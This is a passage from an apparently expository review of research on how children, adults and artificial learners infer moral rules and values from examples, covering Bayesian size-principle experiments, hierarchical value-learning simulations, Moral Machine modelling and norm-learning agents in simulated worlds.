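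Participants' doubts about how the examples were sampled could produce this pattern. If they had prior odds of 7 to 3 and thought there was a one in six chance that the video would show only this group whatever the rule, the predictions would be 28, 34, 54 and 70 per cent. Fitting four results with two adjustable numbers is too easy to count as a test, and participants may instead have had very different priors, which the averages would hide. But the calculation shows that a small suspicion about where examples come from can affect predictions more than a large prior does.

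The adults also judged a visitor to the island, a purple, spiky creature called a Zorg. When the violators came from the 20 per cent group, 42 per cent of answers applied the rule to the visitor, compared with 28 per cent for the island's other group. If participants had considered only a rule for one group and a rule for everyone, they should not have applied the rule to the visitor more often than to the other group. This may be because they had seen members of the other group wearing ribbons without being marked in the video, but had no such evidence about visitors.

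Partington and colleagues repeated the test over video calls with 120 children aged 5 to 8, using only the 20 and 80 per cent groups. The 7- and 8-year-olds responded to group size much as adults did. They applied the rule to everyone they were asked about in 24 per cent of trials when the violators came from the small group and 55 per cent when the violators came from the large one. For 5- and 6-year-olds the figures were 62 and 58 per cent, so group size made no clear difference. Each percentage comes from only about 50 trials.

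The children's own descriptions of the rule were more sensitive to which group the violators came from. Across all ages, 45 per cent of the rules they stated were narrow when the violators came from the small group, compared with 31 per cent for the large group, and the difference grew with age. Younger children can use similar evidence to infer preferences. In an earlier experiment, 3- and 4-year-olds saw someone take blue flowers from a box that held mostly red circles, and inferred that the person liked blue flowers. Partington and colleagues suggest that children treat preferences as personal but readily extend norms from one person to others.

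A learner needs some bias towards wider rules in any case. The narrowest hypothesis about the office is that the rule binds only the three people the manager spoke to, and the size principle favours it over a rule for contractors by 37 to 1. Without a prior against such hypotheses, a learner would never apply a rule to anyone new. Of the rules that children stated, 5 per cent were similarly narrow, covering only certain members of a group.

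The experiment tested real people, so it is good evidence that humans can infer a rule's scope from four examples. It provides little evidence about larger problems, because the island had just two groups, each with a name and a colour. People in an office differ in seniority, employer, team and working hours, and a rule's scope could depend on one or more of these. The learner then needs a prior over all the possible groupings, which the size principle does not provide.

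### When nobody has mentioned a case

No matter how many rules a child learns, they don't cover most actions. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols found that people who learn prohibitions tend to infer that anything not forbidden is allowed, which philosophers call the principle of natural liberty. People who learn permissions tend to infer that anything not explicitly allowed is forbidden.

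Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, tested this on 80 adults with a story about mice on a farm with four barns. The mice had only two rules. For half the participants, the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn. For the other half, the rules prohibited visiting those barns. Everyone then rated whether a mouse was permitted to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions.

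These inferences make sense if the teacher knows the rules and is trying to be informative. Suppose she would mention a ban on the green barn nine times out of ten if there were one. Her silence favours "no ban" by 10 to 1. If she would mention it only one time in ten, her silence favours "no ban" by just 10 to 9. As with the office manager, the conclusion depends on how the examples were chosen. If nobody meant a list of prohibitions to be complete, a machine that learns from it has no good reason to treat everything else as permitted.

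Stegall and colleagues also gave 103 children aged 4 to 6 a simpler version. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said the green barn was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay, which falls just short of statistical significance. Children and adults differed when the rules were obligations, such as "Mice have to go into the red barn". Adults leaned towards thinking a mouse was also allowed to visit the green barn, whereas 23 of 33 children said it was not okay.

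Young children also infer norms that nobody has stated. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), cited by Stegall and colleagues, reports that 3-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing one action. The norm affected how the children behaved and what they enforced on others. The size principle can't explain this alone, because it compares rules of different widths, and these children first had to conclude that there was a rule. They may have a strong prior that people are supposed to do what adults do on purpose. Such a prior speeds up learning but also leads learners to infer norms that don't exist.

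Adults can make a similar mistake. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025), participants read stories that said only that an action was unsafe, for example that purple berries are poisonous to Glerks. They then wrote what they would tell a child if they were a Glerk parent. Later participants read only one of these messages before writing their own. Over four generations, more and more messages said not to eat the berries but gave no reason. Across five stories of this kind, average agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 to 4.32 on a six-point scale, and agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

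### Where the concepts come from

Nativists hold that important parts of morality are innate. The legal scholar John Mikhail, for example, models moral judgement on Noam Chomsky's theory of language, as Phelan explains in a review of Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition*. Nativists object that the statistical account assumes much of what it should explain. Before children can choose between a rule against propping doors open and a rule against letting them stand open, they need the concepts of an agent, an act, a cause, an outcome and a prohibition. The size principle selects among rules built from these concepts, but does not produce the concepts.

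This is true, but how much it matters depends on what the account is meant to explain. Nichols (2021), in *Rational rules*, calls his theory empiricist because its learning procedures are general-purpose, not specific to morality. A defender can add that children also use the concepts of cause and intention to understand falling cups and people looking for their keys, so having these concepts does not require a moral grammar. The concept of being forbidden is harder to explain this way.

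Nativists also object that the rules in these experiments are too simple. Ordinary morality and law include self-defence, duress, negligence and a duty to rescue, and applying them means comparing what a person did with what they could have done instead. No experiment on ribbons or barns shows that children could learn such rules from examples. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend even to rules that depend on both who acts and who is affected. Evidence that statistical learning could produce a rule also doesn't establish that children learn it that way.

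For an artificial learner, it matters less whether the concepts are innate, since a designer can supply them, but they have to be in the hypothesis space. If a gridworld agent's candidate rules refer only to where objects end up, the agent cannot distinguish moving an object from leaving it where somebody else put it, however many examples it sees.

### Group bias

Many psychologists explain narrow rules by a bias about groups. In experiments by Steven Roberts and colleagues, children heard that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another, and most then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries. The researchers proposed that learning what a group regularly does makes people disapprove, fairly automatically, of members who do otherwise. Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes similarly argue that children assume every norm applies only within some category.

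The island experiment was designed to distinguish this explanation from statistical learning. The same share of each group wore ribbons, so reacting to what each group regularly does cannot explain why answers changed with the group's size. If groups automatically triggered narrow rules, the youngest children should also have inferred narrow rules, but they mostly inferred wide ones.

However, Roberts and colleagues used general statements about groups, while the island video marked individual violations. A sentence such as "Hibbles eat red berries" may suggest a boundary that four marked individuals do not. Partington and colleagues also argue that earlier studies were wrong to compare children's answers with random guessing. Even an unbiased learner favours a narrow rule when all the evidence comes from one group, so a preference for narrow rules is not in itself a sign of bias. The researchers'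 earlier meta-analysis, which covered 1,369 children, found that children's inferences were appropriately sensitive to the evidence.

None of this rules out group bias in everyday life. Participants judged invented creatures as outsiders, whereas people tend to favour a group they belong to, even when an experimenter has assigned them to it at random. Bias could also affect whose violations people notice or report, and a learner who reasoned perfectly from those reports would still infer a narrow rule.

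### Wide rules and changing minds

May accepts much of Nichols's account but doubts that it covers enough of morality. Many ordinary wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A theory of why people prefer narrow rules must also explain how they learn the many wide rules that cover such wrongs.

The size principle allows for this, because a single clear example outside the narrow rule eliminates that rule. A child who hears someone scolded for forgetting a birthday knows that the rule covers more than deliberate insults. It is unclear whether children hear enough such examples. If parents mostly correct what children do, rather than what they fail to do, the account predicts that children will learn rules about omissions later or less reliably. None of the experiments described here tested that prediction.

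May also points out that the evidence in Nichols's model is mainly what parents or society call a violation, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. A child who reasons correctly from biased corrections will learn a biased rule. An artificial agent that learns this way will at best discover what its teachers treat as wrong, including their prejudices.

May's last objection concerns adults who change their minds. American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades, across age groups and religious denominations, so the arrival of a new generation can explain only a small part of the change. May thinks a larger part came from people who learned that a child, friend or colleague they already loved and respected was gay. They could not consistently accept that person's relationship while condemning others like it, and many resolved the conflict by accepting all such relationships.

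Nichols argues that different evidence can lead people to more inclusive moral views. A relative coming out is new information, but the size principle uses only examples of people breaking or following a rule. To change its view in response to such information, a learner would also have to notice that two of its own judgements conflict and decide which one to give up.

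## Learning priors from other rules and other people

When the office manager spoke to three contractors about eating at their desks, the newcomer's conclusion depended partly on how common the newcomer thought office-wide rules were. People can learn such a prior from other rules instead of guessing it afresh each time. Someone who has worked in five offices knows roughly what office rules are like and can use that knowledge in the sixth.

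A learner of this kind infers each rule, or each person's values, and at the same time infers what those rules or values tend to have in common. Evidence about one case changes these more general beliefs, which become the prior for the next case. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayesian learning. Psychologists call the general beliefs overhypotheses, a term they took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

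### Expecting new rules to resemble old ones

A rule about fire doors could be act-based, forbidding people only to prop a door open, or outcome-based, forbidding them also to walk past an open one. Suppose the newcomer expects one rule in ten to be outcome-based, and gives that expectation as much weight as m rules they have actually learned. Once they have learned n rules in this office, k of them outcome-based,

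probability that the next rule is outcome-based = (0.1 × m + k) ÷ (m + n)

Three outcome-based rules in a row raise the probability from 10 to 31 per cent if m is 10, and to 78 per cent if m is 1. A low m suits a newcomer who thinks that each office sticks to one kind of rule but doesn't yet know which kind this office has, because a few examples are then enough to tell.

The overhypothesis also changes what the newcomer learns from a single reprimand. In the earlier example, a reprimand for propping a door open favoured the act-based rule by 5 to 1. A newcomer who knew no other rules in this office would then put the chance that the rule also covers walking past at 2 per cent. After the same reprimand, a newcomer who already knew three outcome-based rules would put it at 8 per cent if m is 10, and at 41 per cent if m is 1.

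Ayars and Nichols ran three studies to see whether people form overhypotheses about rules. In the first, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome (act-based) or three rules against allowing one (outcome-based) before seeing a new rule. Those who had learned the outcome-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second study, everyone saw outcome-based rules, either one or three, so a difference could not come from act-based rules pushing some participants the opposite way, as it could have in the first. Three rules had a larger effect than one, as the formula predicts (with m at 1, the probabilities are 55 per cent after one rule and 78 per cent after three).

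In the third study, some participants read examples of strict liability laws, which hold people responsible even for accidents. They were then more likely than the others to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

These results are consistent with Ayars and Nichols's suggestion that people learned to expect act-based rules from earlier rules, but they don't establish it. The formula includes the prior's value and weight but not how people acquired it, so a person born expecting one outcome-based rule in ten would respond to the three new rules exactly like a person who learned that expectation in childhood. To determine whether the expectation is learned, researchers would need to know what rules children hear, and whether children who hear more outcome-based rules come to expect more of them.

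May questions how much it matters whether these priors are innate or learned. On Nichols's account, act-based rules are common because they are easy to follow and enforce, but a nativist could argue that, for the same reason, evolution favoured minds that expect them. The value of m matters more than the prior's origin for predicting what a learner will do next. A learner gives up an innate expectation with a low m after a few contrary rules, but can keep a learned one with a high m through dozens.

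### Valuing people through principles

Overhypotheses can concern people's values as well as rules. For example, societies differ in how much a person should favour relatives. Hiring one's brother over a stranger is considered corrupt in some societies and a strong obligation in others. A child has to learn the local norm from individual adults' decisions, then apply it to people those adults have never met.

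Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a model of this problem. It gives each person a welfare, a single number that covers whatever is good or bad for them. A selfish person maximises their own. Anyone else maximises

(1 − g) × own welfare + g × the sum, over all other people, of (weight on that person × that person's welfare)

where g runs from 0 for complete selfishness to 1 for complete selflessness. This extends the earlier model of the considerate walker, who gave some weight to the cleaner's reward, to a whole society.

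The model derives its weights from six principles, each covering one kind of relationship, because a learner that had to find a separate weight for every pair of people would know nothing about anyone new. The table describes the principles and gives an invented example of how much one woman cares about each.

| Principle | Whom it covers | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The person herself | 0.50 |
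| Kin | Relatives | 0.20 |
| In-group | Members of a group that the culture treats as morally relevant, such as a nation or religion | 0.15 |
| All people | Everyone else, without exception | 0.05 |
| Direct reciprocity | Particular people she cooperates with, such as friends and neighbours | 0.05 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends | 0.05 |

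Her weight on herself is 0.50, so g = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Her weight on another person is the sum of the weights on the principles that cover them. A brother who belongs to her in-group gets 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40, and a stranger who belongs to none of her groups gets 0.05. Suppose she can give up 10 units of welfare so that one of them gains 30. For her brother, this is worth −0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 30 = 1, so she would make the trade. For the stranger, it is worth −4.25, and she would refuse unless the stranger gained more than 200.

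A learner who knows how much weight a person gives each principle can predict how she will treat a cousin the learner has never seen. There is also less to learn, since 20 people have 380 weights on one another but only 120 on principles. The actual reduction is smaller, because the learner cannot see who has a reciprocal relationship with whom and has to infer that from behaviour too.

The hierarchy adds a further saving. The model assumes that each person's six weights vary around an average for their group, and the learner infers the average and the individuals together. A simplified version of the calculation has the same form as the one for rules:

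estimate for one person = (m × group average + n × what their own n choices suggest) ÷ (m + n)

Suppose the contractors in the office put an average weight of 0.30 on kin, and m is 2. The newcomer then estimates a weight of 0.30 for a contractor they have never observed. If two of this contractor's choices suggest a weight of 0.10, the estimate falls to 0.20, and after 18 such choices it is 0.12. The newcomer judges an unfamiliar person by their group until the person's own choices outweigh the group average. This is efficient when members of a group share values, but unfair to anyone whose values differ from those of their group.

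### What a learner found out about a simulated society

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference on a simulated society of 20 agents. Each agent had one relative and belonged to one of two equal groups. In some of the decisions the learner watched, an agent could accept a loss to give another agent a larger benefit. In the rest, an agent chose which of two other agents would receive a benefit. The amounts varied at random, so no two decisions were alike. Most of the decisions the learner saw were made by its own relatives and group members, as they would be for a child.

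The researchers compared the learner's beliefs after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 decisions. The learner quickly found the weights for its relatives and its own group, but was still very uncertain about the out-group. It worked out early who belonged to the wider cooperative community. It was slower to identify pairs with a direct reciprocal relationship, and made more mistakes about them, because such pairs were rare.

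The learner is uncertain about the out-group because it estimates a separate average for each group, so it learns almost nothing about the out-group's values from its own group's decisions. If it had assumed a single average for everyone, it would have been confident about both groups. Its estimates would have been roughly right, because the researchers gave the two groups similar values. If the groups had differed, the same assumption would have made it confident in wrong estimates.

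Much of the learner's success came from what the researchers supplied. They gave it the six principles that had produced the behaviour, so it never had to handle a missing one. They also gave it each agent's relatives and group memberships, and the effect of each decision on the welfare of everyone involved. The learner assumed the agents' actual choice rule, Boltzmann rationality with β = 5, under which an agent picks an option worth 1 more than the alternative over 99 per cent of the time. The gains and losses in welfare averaged 10 or more, so the agents rarely made a serious mistake.

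The simulation also doesn't show that a handful of decisions would be enough. The learner saw 500 decisions among 20 agents, an average of 25 each, whereas the adults in the island experiment inferred a rule from four violations. The comparison is not quite fair, since the learner was estimating six quantities for every agent and the adults were choosing between two readings of one rule.

This test used no human judgements. It shows that a learner could recover people's values if those values had the structure the model assumes, which they may not always have. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a parent may normally favour her own child but must not do so as a chaperone on a school trip, so the weights depend on the situation. Their formula also leaves out what somebody deserves through effort or merit. It puts all goods on one scale, although people often refuse to trade certain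 values for others. Most people also belong to several groups at once, some of which an observer cannot see.

### Which values the learner adopts

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways a learner can acquire its own values once it knows what everyone around it values.

In external alignment, the learner chooses weights that minimize the squared difference, on each principle, from the weights of the people it values. Each person counts in proportion to how much the learner values them, so the best weights are a weighted average of those people's weights. Suppose a child values her caregiver at 1 and nine other people at 0.1 each. If the caregiver puts 0.40 on the in-group and the other nine each put 0.20 on it, the child's own weight is (1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.20) ÷ 1.9, or about 0.31. If she valued the caregiver at 5, it would be about 0.37.

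A child who is at first attached only to her caregiver copies the caregiver's weights. Those weights lead her to value other people too, and she then takes some account of those people's weights. In the simulation, learners with a strong attachment ended up with their caregiver's values, and learners with a weak one ended up near the average of their group.

Learners can also form attachments to a moral exemplar such as Martin Luther King Jr. When the researchers added an exemplar with impartial values to a society that favoured relatives and the in-group, the society's values shifted within one generation. The shift was larger when the exemplar influenced 75 per cent of the agents than when it influenced 25 per cent. The shift lasted into later generations but grew only if the exemplar kept influencing people after death, as saints do through retold stories. The same process would let a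 demagogue narrow people's concern to their own group.

External alignment averages existing values, so it can spread and mix them but can't produce a value outside their range. May sees a similar gap in explanations of moral change through social learning. News that more people are becoming vegetarian reduces how much meat others eat, but this doesn't explain why the first people changed their minds.

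Internal alignment is an answer to that question, and to the conflict that May describes in parents who love a gay child but condemn gay relationships. The learner has an attachment to a particular person that its principles do not explain, so it changes the principles to fit. Suppose a man values ten members of his in-group at 0.4 each and ten outsiders at 0, because his only weight is 0.4 on the in-group. He then becomes close friends with one outsider, whom he values at 1, which raises his average value for the ten outsiders to 0.1. The weights that fit his feelings best, again by squared difference, are now 0.1 on all people and 0.3 on the in-group. The members of his in-group still get 0.4, but the nine outsiders he has never met now get 0.1 instead of 0.

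The principle that gains weight depends on who the friend is. In the simulations, an attachment to an outsider who belonged to the cooperative community mostly raised the weight on indirect reciprocity. If the outsider did not belong to that community either, only the principle covering all people could explain the attachment, so its weight rose instead. Hatred had the opposite effect, so an agent with impartial values who came to hate one member of another group put less weight on people in general.

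Real people can respond to this conflict in other ways. The father of a gay child can decide that his child is an exception, define the group differently, or become less attached to his child. He may also live with the inconsistency or never notice it. The model holds attachments and groups fixed, so only the principles can change. It describes one possible outcome but doesn't predict how often people reach it.

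Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then ran both processes over many generations, starting from a society that cared mostly about relatives and the in-group. In every generation, some agents became attached to somebody besides their caregiver. When 5 per cent of agents formed these attachments at random, values barely changed. At 15 per cent, impartial principles took over after many generations, and at 25 per cent they dominated after three. When agents instead became attached to people in proportion to how often they met them, most attachments stayed within the group. Even at 25 per cent, impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the others. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed at any of these rates.

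A simulated society that began with impartial values kept them even though its members formed attachments mostly within their own groups. The researchers call this a possible "moral ratchet", reasoning that impartial principles already cover the people in one's own group. The result may depend on the simulation's settings, though. Under the formula, agents still value a close friend in the group more than the principles explain, and some extra weight on the in-group would explain part of the difference. The simulation also left out new hatreds, which had narrowed individual agents' values. The result is therefore weak evidence that moral progress is hard to reverse.

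Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest building machines that learn values through these two processes, with a set of principles built in and weights that depend partly on the people around them. The designer would then have to decide whose values the machine gives most weight to. For the simulated child, attachment to a caregiver determines this. Internal alignment also needs attachments, which the researchers set themselves in the simulations.

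### Predicting real answers to dilemmas

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the hierarchical part of this approach to data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each scenario, the car either stays on course or swerves, and the choice determines which people or animals die. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people.

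The scenarios use 20 characters, such as an old man, a female doctor or a dog. The researchers translated the characters and their circumstances into 18 features, including being old, being a doctor and crossing on a red light. Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the feature weights of the characters it saves. The probability that a respondent chooses to swerve rises with the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course. As in the simulated society, individuals' weights vary around a group average.

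The model also learns which weights are correlated across people. If people who care more about infants tend to care more about pregnant women, a respondent's choices about infants are evidence about how that respondent would choose when a pregnant woman is involved. These correlations are another overhypothesis, which the simulated learner lacked because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treated variation in each principle as independent of the others.

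For the main test, the researchers selected 10,000 people who had completed a session of 13 scenarios. From these they drew samples of 4 to 128 respondents, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models, each of which lacked something:

- one set of weights for everyone, attached to the characters themselves
- one set of weights for everyone, attached to the 18 features
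- separate weights for each person, with no group average

The full model predicted best, and its accuracy improved as the number of respondents grew. The model without a group average did not improve, because it estimated each person's 18 weights from that person's eight answers alone, which were too few to determine them. The full model had the same eight answers per person but could fill the gaps using other people's answers. Features also worked better than characters, because a choice to save an old man is evidence about how the respondent values old women too.

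This is direct evidence that pooling helps with real people when each has supplied only eight answers, but it concerns a narrow kind of prediction. The last five answers came from the same session and the same kind of scenario as the first eight. Respondents chose on a screen who would die in an imaginary crash, with every outcome certain and every relevant fact in view. The researchers chose the 18 features by hand from scenarios whose designers had already decided what could vary. Since nobody in a scenario is the respondent's relative, friend or neighbour, the test doesn't show whether the six principles describe how people value one another.

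Kim and colleagues also checked the model against how long people took to answer, using 22,451 answers from 1,727 respondents in the United States and leaving out any that took over two minutes. People were slower when the model put the probability of swerving close to 50 per cent. The model had not used response times, so this result supports the idea that it measures how evenly balanced a dilemma seems. The result doesn't specifically support the hierarchy, because any model that could pick out the difficult dilemmas would show the same pattern.

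Kim and colleagues also fitted the model to 99 respondents from Denmark. The average weights for the group differed noticeably from the weights for individual respondents, so a machine that acted on the average would be wrong about many of them. They leave open how to combine individuals' weights into one decision for a car.

### Where the highest prior comes from

In a hierarchical model, the learner can get the prior for each level from the level above, except at the top, where the prior has to come from somewhere else. The top-level prior also has the least evidence to correct it. A hundred decisions are a hundred pieces of evidence about one person, but that person is one piece of evidence about their group, and the group is one piece of evidence about groups in general. The simulated society had two groups, and Kim and colleagues treated each of their samples as a single group. Neither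 learner could have found out much about how groups vary, so the researchers chose that part of the prior themselves.

A child who grows up in a single community is in much the same position. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think people do not have to learn to give others' welfare some weight, because this is part of a universal core of morality. They leave open whether the six principles are innate or children construct them from more abstract ideas.

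The best-known evidence for an early moral disposition comes from a 2007 study by the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched one character struggle to climb a hill, a helper push it up and a hinderer push it down. The psychologists reported that most of the infants then reached for the helper. If infants less than a year old prefer those who help others, they probably did not learn this from being told about rules.

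A coordinated replication across many laboratories, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, found evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill scene. It concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later, or does not exist. A multi-laboratory study with a common procedure should count for more than the original small experiments, so the hill scene is no longer good evidence that infants are born preferring helpers.

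The result is weaker evidence against the learning models than it might seem, because the replication tested whether infants prefer helpers, not whether they recognise help. An infant could understand that one character is helping another to reach its goal and still have no preference for reaching for the helper. External alignment doesn't need this preference, as it starts from an attachment to a caregiver and the ability to infer what the caregiver values. If a preference for helpers appears only later, children may learn it through external alignment, or it may take time to mature.

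Hierarchical learners depend more on the expectation that people in the same group have similar values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite experiments by Powell and Spelke in which infants too young to talk expected members of a social group to act alike. An infant with that expectation can treat one person's behaviour as evidence about another's, as the model does through its group average. The hill scene does not test this expectation, because it shows how individuals treat one another but not which groups they belong to.

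## Inferring a community's norms by watching its members

A newcomer to an office can learn a rule without hearing anyone state it if they assume that the people there share norms but not desires. When many people act against their own interests in the same way, a norm explains their behavior better than their all happening to want the same thing.

In the lobby, detours by three different people raised the probability of a rule from 10 to 75 per cent. If one person had instead gone round the patch on three different days, and each person always took the same route, the probability would have risen to only 25 per cent, because the second and third detours would have added no evidence.

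Compliance is stronger evidence of a rule when people give up more to comply. In the earlier planning example, the door was worth 10 and the detour added two steps. If breaking the rule carries a penalty of 4 and β is 1, a person takes the detour with probability 0.88 when there is a rule and 0.22 when there isn't, so seeing one detour multiplies the odds of a rule by about 4. If the detour added six steps, the probabilities would be 0.54 and 0.04, and seeing one detour would multiply the odds by about 12.

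Violations, by contrast, are weaker evidence against a rule when complying takes more effort, since people who accept the rule may still break it to avoid the trouble. Seeing someone walk straight across divides the odds that a rule exists by 6.5 when the detour adds two steps, but by only 2.1 when it adds six. An observer who underestimates the effort will therefore give each violation too much weight.

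### Norms and desires in people's judgements

A norm can change what people want as well as what they do, so how much an observer infers from a violation depends on which of these effects they think the norm has. Suppose a norm against littering halves the number of people who want to drop their rubbish, and also halves the chance that those who want to will do it. Littering is then a quarter as likely where the norm exists. An observer who gave the norm a 50 per cent chance of existing lowers that to 20 per cent after seeing someone litter. An observer who believes in only one of the two effects lowers it to 33 per cent.

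Tan and Ong gave 200 US adults two illustrated stories to test which effects people believe in. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table after a meal, and Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up or say nothing.

The researchers split the participants into five groups for each story. Four groups supplied the models' inputs, such as how likely the norm was and how likely somebody was to return a tray if they wanted to. The fifth group judged how likely the norm and the desires were, given what the characters did. Each model predicted the fifth group's average answers from the other groups' answers. The table shows the correlations.

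| What the model includes | Tray story | Littering story |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The first four groups' answers clearly supported the model in which norms affect both desires and actions. Participants thought that if there was a norm, people were more likely to want to return a tray, and also more likely to return it whether or not they wanted to. The correlations are less decisive, because that model predicted the littering judgements best but did no better than a model without norms in the tray story. Averaged over the two stories, the three models that contain both norms and desires scored similarly (0.939, 0.931 and 0.905). Tan and Ong suspect that participants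 had different theories of norms, and that averaging hid the differences.

Participants combined evidence from two people. Their belief in the norm fell when Avery littered and rose again if Darcy objected. But each story had only one person acting and one reacting, so participants never saw several people bear the same burden. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people combine such observations. Many participants were also sure of both norms from the start, so seeing someone comply could raise their confidence only slightly. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the test in a setting where people have no idea what the norms are.

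### A learner in a simulated society

Tan and Ninell Oldenburg later developed an artificial learner that also assumes that norms are shared. They adapted its world from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from Google DeepMind. Agents gather apples, each worth 1, and lose 0.01 with every action. Apples grow back faster where more are left, and more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. Agents can clean the river or pay one another in apples. Each agent has its own territory, and its appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

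The norms are logical rules about this world. A prohibition forbids any action with a certain result, such as moving onto a square that has an apple and is in somebody else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, a cleaner has 20 steps to clean it. The researchers generated 68 candidate norms by combining features of the world with different thresholds.

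An agent normally plans to gather apples, with a penalty of 1 for each prohibition it breaks. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to planning how to fulfil it, while still obeying the prohibitions, and then goes back to gathering apples. This saves computation, but the agent can't prepare for an obligation before the trigger occurs.

Agents learn norms by inverse planning, with β set to 1. For each norm, an agent uses its planner to predict what the others would do if that were the only norm, then updates its belief in the norm by Bayes' rule. It starts by giving each of the 68 norms a probability of 5 per cent, and obeys a norm once its probability reaches 95 per cent. The odds must therefore rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361, so six actions that are each three times as likely with the norm as without it are enough.

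In the main experiment, the learner spent 300 steps among three experienced agents who were certain of up to five norms. The researchers ran each condition 13 times. With two prohibitions and three obligations in force, the learner learned most of them in that time, whereas the trial-and-error methods that Oldenburg and Tan cite needed millions of steps. With all five norms in force, agents also collected more reward and fewer of their fields dried out, mainly because they kept the river clean.

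The comparison in speed heavily favors the learner, because it could see every action, had a reasonably accurate model of how the world worked, and had a list of candidate norms that included the right ones. Learning so much from watching is still an achievement, since the language models in NormGym improved their beliefs mostly after their own violations and hardly at all after seeing others comply. People doing the same task, however, told Li and colleagues that they relied on watching.

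The learner also believed in many norms that did not exist. Recall is the share of real norms it believed in, and precision is the share of its believed norms that were real. The table gives both for the condition with five real norms, along with the approximate number of norms they imply.

| Step | Recall | Precision | Real norms believed | False norms believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
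| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 3 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4 | 9 |

With more evidence, the learner found more real norms but added false ones even faster. The fault probably lies in its assumptions, because a learner that only lacked data should have dropped false norms as the data came in. The number of false norms also hardly depended on the number of real ones. With one real norm, recall was 0.57 and precision 0.06, which again implies about nine false norms.

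Very small errors in those assumptions can produce this result. The learner saw three agents act for 300 steps each, a total of 900 actions. If it counts every action as separate evidence, it will assign a false norm a probability of 95 per cent once that norm predicts the average action 0.7 per cent better than the alternative.

### Hard duties

The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner, but the learner's average belief in that duty was only 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer had to run after a moving cleaner, and Oldenburg and Tan think this difficulty often led the learner to infer that the duty did not exist.

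This error comes from the likelihood. The learner expected too much compliance, so it counted each violation too heavily against the norm. An observer in the lobby would make the same mistake by assuming that the detour adds two steps when it adds six. A higher prior on the norm would only delay the error.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' models of failed plans suggest a remedy, since they can recognise a goal that somebody fails to achieve. A farmer who chases the cleaner but misses the deadline has still made an effort, and a learner that compared this effort with the farmer's self-interest could treat it as evidence for the duty. Oldenburg and Tan recommend that future learners distinguish failing to fulfil a norm from having no norm to fulfil.

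### Regularities that look like rules

One of the false norms forbade agents to move when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. Nobody broke it, because regular cleaning kept the river below that level. The learner's planner may also have made the observed cleaning count as evidence for the norm, since agents who had to stand still whenever the river became too dirty would have a good reason to clean it.

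Methods that infer constraints from behaviour commonly struggle to tell whether people avoid something because a rule forbids it or because they have no reason to do it. If nobody walks into the far corner of a lobby, the corner may be off limits or there may be nothing there. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain that learners tend to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, and that demonstrators with different goals can correct this. For example, someone who has to water a plant in the corner will show whether people may go there.

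One test of the idea used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The learner was given the robot's goal in each of ten tasks but not the positions of the walls. When it learned from a single task, it inferred false walls that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Inferring a separate set of walls for each task and averaging them didn't work either. When the learner searched for one set of walls that fitted all ten tasks, it recovered most of the maze.

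This supports the assumption that a shared constraint is easier to find when desires differ, but it also shows how much variety a learner may need. Kim and colleagues proved that a learner can fully identify a constraint from as many different demonstrators as there are state-action combinations, provided that the constraint keeps each of them from doing better. For a lobby with 100 cells and five possible moves, that would be 500 people. The researchers consider full identification the wrong aim, since a learner only has to be right about the places its own tasks will take it. It can learn this from a large enough random sample of tasks, as long as its future tasks are of the same kind.

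The agents in the apple world varied little in this way. They had different roles and territories, but they all wanted apples, and each apple was worth the same to all of them. A habit that followed from wanting apples would therefore appear in every agent, just as a norm would.

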